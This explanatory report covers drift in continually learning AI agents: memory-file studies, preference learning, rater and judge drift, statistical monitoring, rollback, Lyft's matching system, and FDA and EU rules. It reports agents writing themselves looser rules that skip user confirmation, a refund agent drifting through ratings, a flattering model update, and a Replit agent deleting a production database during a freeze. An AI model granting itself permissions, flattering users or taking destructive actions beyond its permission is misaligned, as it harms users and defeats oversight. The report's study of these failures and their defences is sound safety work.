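OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that can run commands, manage files and send messages for its user. It keeps text files on the user's preferences, its own instructions and how to use its tools, which it reloads in later sessions. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) tested whether everyday conversations, with no attacker involved, could lead OpenClaw to write risky rules into these files.

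They used 70 simulated conversations of 24 turns each, in English and Chinese. After each one they examined the changes to the files for three kinds of looser habit: acting with less authorisation, using tools more widely, and skipping checks. Each kind gets a severity from 0 to 3, and the score for a file is

file weight × (sum of the three severities)/3.

The main memory and instruction files have a weight of 3. Suppose a user in a hurry tells the agent it needn't check a certain email with them, and the agent writes in its main memory that it should send emails without asking. If that scores 3 for authorisation, 0 for tools and 3 for skipped checks, the file's score is 6. The average total per conversation ranged from 3.9 with Grok 4.20 to 6.7 with MiniMax M2.7, and was 5.5 with GPT-5.4. Adding an explicit attack to the conversation often raised the score only slightly, and sometimes lowered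 it.

A language model had written the conversations around patterns such as the gradual erosion of confirmations, so they may be more likely than ordinary use to produce risky edits. The researchers also built 50 conversations from real exchanges with chatbots. These produced lower scores, but every model still made some risky edits. In a check of 40 edits, the scoring rules flagged 87% of those that most human reviewers considered risky, but also many that the reviewers considered minor.

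The score measures what the agent wrote, so the study does not show how often the new rules led to harm. The researchers showed that one conversation can loosen an agent's rules, but they reset the files after every conversation, so they did not show how the changes build up over months.

Their defence, StateGuard, has other AI models review each edit after a conversation and undo the risky ones. The strictest version reduced the average score to 0.14 or less and cost under half a cent per conversation. But it also undid between 49% and 61% of harmless edits, which would make a personal assistant much less useful, so the researchers suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful edits.

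### Keeping up with a changed preference

Users want some of their agent's habits to change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk et al., 2026) gives the example of Kate, who asks an agent for a drink. On the first day it asks what she likes, and she says Coke. On the second day it brings Coke, but she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, as she is now. Later, when she is sleepy again, it brings tea, but she has come to prefer coffee.

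The agent can learn by asking the user a question before it acts or by being corrected afterwards. The researchers tested both with 40 simulated users who asked a household robot for help and whose preferences changed partway through. After a period of learning the new preferences, the agents did a final set of tasks without feedback.

| How the agent learned | Correct before the change | Correct after it |
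|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

The agent that could only ask questions did worse than one with no memory. Once it had stored a preference, it stopped asking about it, so it did not detect that the preference had changed. In a shopping test, however, after the change it did better than the agent with no memory, but still worse than the agents that accepted corrections.

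Liang and colleagues also proved a general version of this result. Suppose preferences change at most K times over T requests, and every request seems clear to the agent. Without corrections, the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T. If the agent updates its memory after the first mistake following each change, the number grows only with K. With 100 requests and one change halfway through, the agent could make 50 mistakes without corrections, but only one with them. The proof assumes that users correct the agent's mistakes, and the simulated users did so reliably, but real people may not always point out a wrong drink.

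### When is drift what the user wanted?

Kate's agent and OpenClaw both write down remarks and act on them later. Good and bad learning can both happen quickly. One correction was enough to teach Kate's agent about tea, and one rating may have been enough to make the refund agent worse. The difference is that Kate's correction identified the mistake and when the correction applied, while a high rating for a refund does not show whether the customer deserved it.

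A better test is whether the agent uses a remark only in the circumstances the user had in mind. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that harmless information can become unsafe when an agent uses it for longer, more widely or with more authority than was originally justified. By this test, an agent adapts as Kate wanted if it remembers that she likes tea when she is sleepy. It would be wrong to serve her tea at every meal, or to treat permission to send one email as permission to send every email.

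The user's approval is not always enough, because other people may be harmed. The refund agent's customers were happy with it, but its employer was paying for the refunds. Users can also approve of changes they would reject if they understood them. In *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, a conceptual paper without data, Yao (2026) argues that an agent can seem more helpful and familiar as it attends less to the user's current request.

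Agents should therefore treat tastes and permissions differently. An agent can update its record of a user's favourite drink after one remark, since a mistake does little harm and the user will notice it. Learning a permission to act without asking from one remark is riskier, because the agent then asks less often and the user has fewer chances to object. It would be safer for the agent to have the user confirm such a permission explicitly and to let it expire.

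Deleting a bad note may not undo its effects. If an agent has already used the note to write a tool or a new workflow, the note's influence can remain there. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing such tools and workflows, or on whether a repaired agent stays safe once it starts learning again.

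## Measuring and approving a system that keeps changing

To tell whether its agent has improved, a company needs to score it consistently, but the people or programs doing the scoring may change too. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, describe a case in which a change of reviewers hid an improvement. The agent's performance also changed when nobody had recorded a release, so the company could not tell from its update log when to retest.

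### An improvement that the scores did not show

The agent, Zara, conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings, in 14 batches about two weeks apart, on nine kinds of behaviour, such as response delays and the structure of the conversation. The raw average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations (SD) a month. But reviewer A had worked almost alone until 21 May, when reviewer B began scoring about half of each batch, and B's scores were 0.79 SD lower than A's.

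Suppose rater A gives an agent an average score of 0 in April, and by June the agent has improved by 0.4. A now gives it 0.4, but rater B, who scores 0.8 lower than A, gives it −0.4. If each rater scores half the June interviews, the average is still 0 despite the improvement.

Having both reviewers score interviews from the same batch makes it possible to correct for this. The agent is the same for both, so if neither reviewer gets harder interviews, the gap between their average scores comes from the reviewers. Zhang and Esposito estimated the gap, converted every batch to A's scale and smoothed the results, giving less weight to noisy batches. On that scale, the agent improved by 0.53 SD. A's scores alone, which need no conversion, rose by a similar amount. Neither method would detect a gradual change in both reviewers' standards.

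One correction would not suit every measure, because B was 1.40 SD stricter than A about delays, nearly agreed with A about structure, and was more lenient about critical failures such as lost data. The adjusted rate of critical failures rose from 2.8% to 6.3% in May, even as the agent's overall score improved, and then fell to 2.5% in August.

### Changes that nobody logged

micro1 released three changes to Zara's behaviour in those months. The largest jump in the adjusted score, 0.34 SD, came in late May, seven weeks after the most recent release. Someone may have changed a setting that the log did not cover, or the supplier may have altered the model behind an unchanged name. The candidates had also changed, since the share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May. The data can't show which explanation is right.

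Such movement limits how long a test result stays useful. Zhang and Esposito estimated that the unexplained changes had a standard deviation of 0.086 per week. If the changes are independent from week to week, the uncertainty grows with the square root of time and reaches 0.086 × √5 = 0.19 after five weeks. Adding the uncertainty in the last measurement brings it to about 0.20, the size of the largest change around a release. After five weeks without new scores, the company could no longer tell whether another change that large had happened. The five-week estimate is rough, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks, and most of the unexplained movement came from the one jump in May.

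Outside evidence supports the direction of the trend. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. But the company had no comparable unevaluated agent, so the study does not show that evaluation caused the improvement.

### A change in behaviour or a loss of ability?

Zara's reviewers saw different interviews in every batch, so their scores could not isolate behavioural drift. For two versions given the same inputs, *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure,

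D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

where g_t(x) is the kind of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering or refusing. If two versions choose differently on 6 of 100 requests, D is 6%. This doesn't reveal which version is better, and D can be zero even if the wording or accuracy of the answers has changed. Comparing only success rates has the opposite weakness. Two versions can each solve 90 of 100 tasks and still differ on ten of them, if each solves five that the other fails.

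The best-known comparison of this kind tested models that newer ones have long since replaced. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the study, one task was to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported, and many people took this as proof that the model had deteriorated.

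However, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller ones, the March version called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite. Both versions seemed to be guessing, and only the usual guess had changed. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study had found a change in behaviour but no evidence of lost ability.

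Chen and colleagues then revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version answered "composite" 98.7% of the time, which gives a score of about 50% on such a test regardless of the model's ability. It had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The new composites included easy ones, such as even numbers, while Narayanan and Kapoor had removed any number with a factor below 30. The March version could therefore handle some easy cases that the June version got wrong with the same prompt. This harms anyone who relies on that prompt, but it does not show that the model had lost the ability, because a different prompt might still have worked.

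Products can break in either case. Willison (2023) complained that developers could not build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without release notes. Dated versions help, but some model names deliberately point to the newest version. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 through such a name. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between two tests run two months apart.

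A single changed answer is weaker evidence of drift, because a model's answers also vary by chance. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day, and interprets this as a sign of a silent change. But when Chen and colleagues put the same questions to the same version again, 2.8% of answers changed for one model and 7.0% for the other. A tester should measure this rate first and then look for drift beyond it.

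### A drift test on eight days of results

A standard method for spotting a small, lasting change is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up disappointing results until they are too many to put down to chance. The documentation of the statistics program JMP gives the rule for an increase as

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k),

where z_t is how far result t lies above its normal level, in standard deviations. The allowance k is normally half the change one wants to detect, and the alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. To detect a fall, one measures how far each result lies below normal.

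Suppose an agent normally completes 90% of its tasks, and its owner tests it on 100 tasks a day. Chance alone gives the daily completion rate a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. To detect a fall to 87%, the owner sets the allowance at 1.5 points and the threshold at 12 points, or four standard deviations.

| Day | Tasks completed | Shortfall from 90 | Shortfall minus 1.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
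| 1 | 91 | −1 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 88 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 90 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 86 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 88 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 85 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 87 | 3 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 84 | 6 | 4.5 | 12.5 |

The alarm goes off on day 8, although no single day was more than two standard deviations below normal. The sum was last at zero on day 3, so the owner should first check what changed around day 4. With these settings, the chart takes about eight days on average to detect a 3-point fall, and gives a false alarm about once in 340 days.

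Repeating an ordinary significance test every day makes a false alarm much more likely. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, 14 independent tests have a 51% chance of producing at least one. Li (2026) ran such a test in *Who Drifted* after every new observation, using a moving window of recent results. It gave a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

Li uses a method that allows constant checking. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, using only past data to choose each bet. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the stake will ever reach 20 is at most 5%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes similar tests for agents that check their own updates and can stop at any moment.

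Many companies use a language model as the judge, and the judge can drift too. Li proposes having the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. The product can't affect those items, so a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. In tests with a real change of judge model, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions instead, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs.

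Another problem is that a fixed baseline may no longer be suitable for an agent that is supposed to learn, as Xie (2026) mentions in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*. If the agent in the table improved to 95% and then fell back to 90%, the chart would not flag the drop unless its owner had raised the reference level.

### The cost of being sure

CUSUM assumes a known normal level and a change that lasts. Before releasing a new version, developers have to compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, that are both uncertain. The number of independent trials they need for each version is about

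n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. For 90% against 87%, this is 7.85 × 0.203 / 0.0009, or about 1,770 trials per version. Smaller differences are far more expensive:

| Old version | New version | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
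| 90% | 80% | about 200 |
| 90% | 87% | about 1,770 |
| 90% | 89% | about 14,750 |
| 90% | 89.9% | about 1.4 million |

A company that releases a version every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, would need about 8,500 trials a day for the new versions alone. For a coding agent, each trial may be a long session. The company would still miss one in five of the releases that were 3 points worse, and if performance never changed, it would get a false alarm about every four days.

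Giving both versions the same tasks makes a difference between them easier to detect, because only the tasks where their results differ affect the comparison. If the old version alone succeeds on 4% of tasks and the new version alone on 1%, about 435 tasks are enough to detect the 3-point difference.

Comparing each version only with the one before can miss a slow decline. If every release lowers the success rate by 0.1 percentage points, each drop is too small for any practical test to detect, but after 30 releases, or about six days at Cursor's pace, the rate has fallen by 3 points. Developers should also compare new versions with a fixed older one.

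A detectable change may also be too small to matter, or hard to interpret. Davis and colleagues ask whether a hospital should update a model when the improvement would be statistically significant but make no difference to patients. They also found that a readmission model at Vanderbilt may have begun to predict more readmissions than happened, which could mean the model had got worse or the hospital had got better at preventing readmissions.

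### What staged release and rollback add

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users first, and to others only if the results are good. Cursor Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so 1% of its traffic would supply 1,770 requests in under a minute. The company would need more than that because requests from the same programmer are not independent, but it could still detect a fall in the accept rate within hours. It also has to watch the right measure, since the flattering GPT-4o update did well in its A/B test.

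micro1 caught one regression before release. On its test channel, reviewers' average overall impression of Zara fell from 8.5 out of 10 in mid-May to 2.9 at the end of June, while engineers were working on how the agent reconnects after a dropped call. The scores on the nine-part checklist barely changed, so a company that relied on the checklist alone would have missed the problem. The regression never reached real candidates, though the records do not show whether the reviewers' scores were the reason.

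Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint limits how long a bad version stays in use, but it doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents, some involving actions that nobody could undo. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes. Restoring an older version of the agent would not bring back the data. For agents that can do such damage, limiting what they may do without permission matters more than rolling back quickly.

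### The argument for continued learning, and Lyft's evidence

Behdin and colleagues argue against freezing an agent once it works, even if testing one that keeps changing is expensive. Their argument applies to any agent that cannot reach the best possible policy with the resources it has but still receives a reliable reward while in use. Such an agent could use the reward to improve, so freezing it gives up performance. A frozen agent also gets worse as the world changes, until people step in and retrain it. Both the decline and the intervention carry risks, so they don't consider freezing the safe choice.

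One of their main examples is Lyft, a company that matches drivers with people who want rides. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe the system, which Lyft introduced everywhere it operated in 2021. It estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours, and updates the estimate V after each match:

V(start) ← V(start) + α[fare + V(destination) − V(start)],

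leaving out a discount for later earnings. Suppose the estimate for Oakland at 7 a.m. is $225. A driver takes a $45 ride to San Francisco, where the estimate on arrival is $190. Together these come to $235, which is $10 more than expected, so with α = 0.1 the Oakland estimate rises to $226. The same $10 measures how good the match is. Every few seconds, the system picks the set of matches with the highest total, so it may send drivers towards places that will soon need them.

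Lyft tested the new system by switching it on and off for whole regions over about a month, on a partly random schedule. Giving it to half the users would not have worked, because all riders share the same drivers. If the system moved drivers to better places, riders in the other half would benefit too. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so Lyft discarded the data around each switch and made each period longer than four hours. Longer periods meant fewer comparisons per week and a longer experiment.

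With the new system on, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, and riders cancelled 3% less often. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

This is good evidence that the system worked, but weaker evidence that continued learning helped. Lyft compared it with a matching method that did not look ahead to drivers' future earnings. Some or perhaps most of the gain may have come from looking ahead, which the system could also do with frozen estimates. The right comparison would have been the same system with its estimates frozen or refreshed once a week, as in earlier ride-matching systems. Lyft's estimates responded to a shortage of drivers in Miami around New Year's Eve and then returned to normal, and a weekly refresh would probably have handled that shortage badly. So continued learning probably helped, but the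 experiment doesn't show by how much.

Lyft also had an easier problem than most companies, because a fare is a clear reward and the system learns only a set of earnings estimates that engineers can inspect. Azagirre and colleagues rejected neural networks as not transparent enough for such a critical part of the service.

### The argument for frozen versions

A test result applies to the version tested. If that version stays fixed, an outside evaluator can repeat the test, and two laboratories can check each other's findings. If the system changes every few hours, the results may be out of date before anyone reads them. Even an unchanged model name may not guarantee an unchanged system. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) asks whether a service that keeps the same dated model name still has the configuration that evaluators tested.

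Freezing a system also makes it easier to establish who is responsible for what it does. After an accident, investigators need to run the version that acted and find out who approved it. A company can save every checkpoint of a learning system, but at Composer's pace it would save about 1,750 a year, and few people will have examined any one of them. In hospitals, a licence may forbid staff to adjust a supplier's model even when they see it failing. Davis and colleagues want suppliers to publish their maintenance plans and hospitals to tell doctors when a model has changed.

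Freezing the weights also helps prevent the manipulation through feedback that Kleine Buening and colleagues warned about. A user can still mislead a frozen model within a conversation, but this does not change the weights that everyone else uses.

Behdin and colleagues reply that developers can make continued learning safer by monitoring it constantly and keeping a fallback policy ready. They accept that their argument fails where the reward is unreliable. This exception is broader than it seems, because thumbs ratings, replies and test results all rewarded behaviour that the developers did not want. Sales and accept rates are easy to collect but may also be unreliable.

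For most systems, the best compromise is to let a copy of the model learn while users get only frozen snapshots, released no faster than the developer can test them for the failures that matter. Behdin and colleagues object that this leaves the timing of updates to people, whose knowledge is limited. But a person's ability to delay an update is a useful safeguard when a mistake could injure someone. A system like Lyft's, with a clear reward and mistakes that soon correct themselves, can reasonably update immediately.

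### What US and EU law would permit

US medical-device law already allows a compromise of this kind. Software that diagnoses illness or guides treatment can count as a medical device, and its maker normally has to return to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" in advance. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without a new application.

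Under the FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, a plan describes each change, explains how the maker will implement and test it, and assesses the benefits and risks. The guidance recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify. These changes may be automatic, but the device has to keep its intended use.

A plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining every three months on recent records with the same inputs, and allow release only if the new version still detects enough cases. It would not cover a version that also predicted kidney injury unless that change was included. A plan to learn from whatever data arrived would be too vague to verify.

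There would not be enough patients to test a model that updated itself every few hours, even though it could in principle do so if each version stayed within the plan and passed its tests. Distinguishing a 90% detection rate from an 87% rate takes about 1,770 patients with sepsis for each version. At the German community hospital where 1.7% of patients had sepsis, that means about 104,000 hospital stays. Testing both versions on the same patients might reduce this to about 26,000, but the maker would also need fresh patients from time to time, and labels that treatment had not altered.

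Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. It requires developers to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to address any such feedback loops, but it sets no numerical limit.

Article 43 requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market and again after a "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. An unplanned change requires a new assessment only if it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

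A continuously updating model could stay on the EU market without a new assessment for each version, as long as it remained within the limits its provider had set out. For many high-risk uses, including recruitment, providers carry out the assessment themselves, whereas the FDA reviews a change plan before approving it. The EU's approach is more flexible but depends more on the provider's honesty and on later inspections.

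These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Recruitment is on the list, so an agent like Zara would probably fall under the December 2027 date if a company used it to assess candidates in the EU. Its provider would then need to explain a jump like the one in May, which micro1 could not do from its release log. A general coding assistant such as Composer is not a medical device and, in ordinary use, is not a high-risk system under the Act, so neither set of rules would limit how often its maker updates it.
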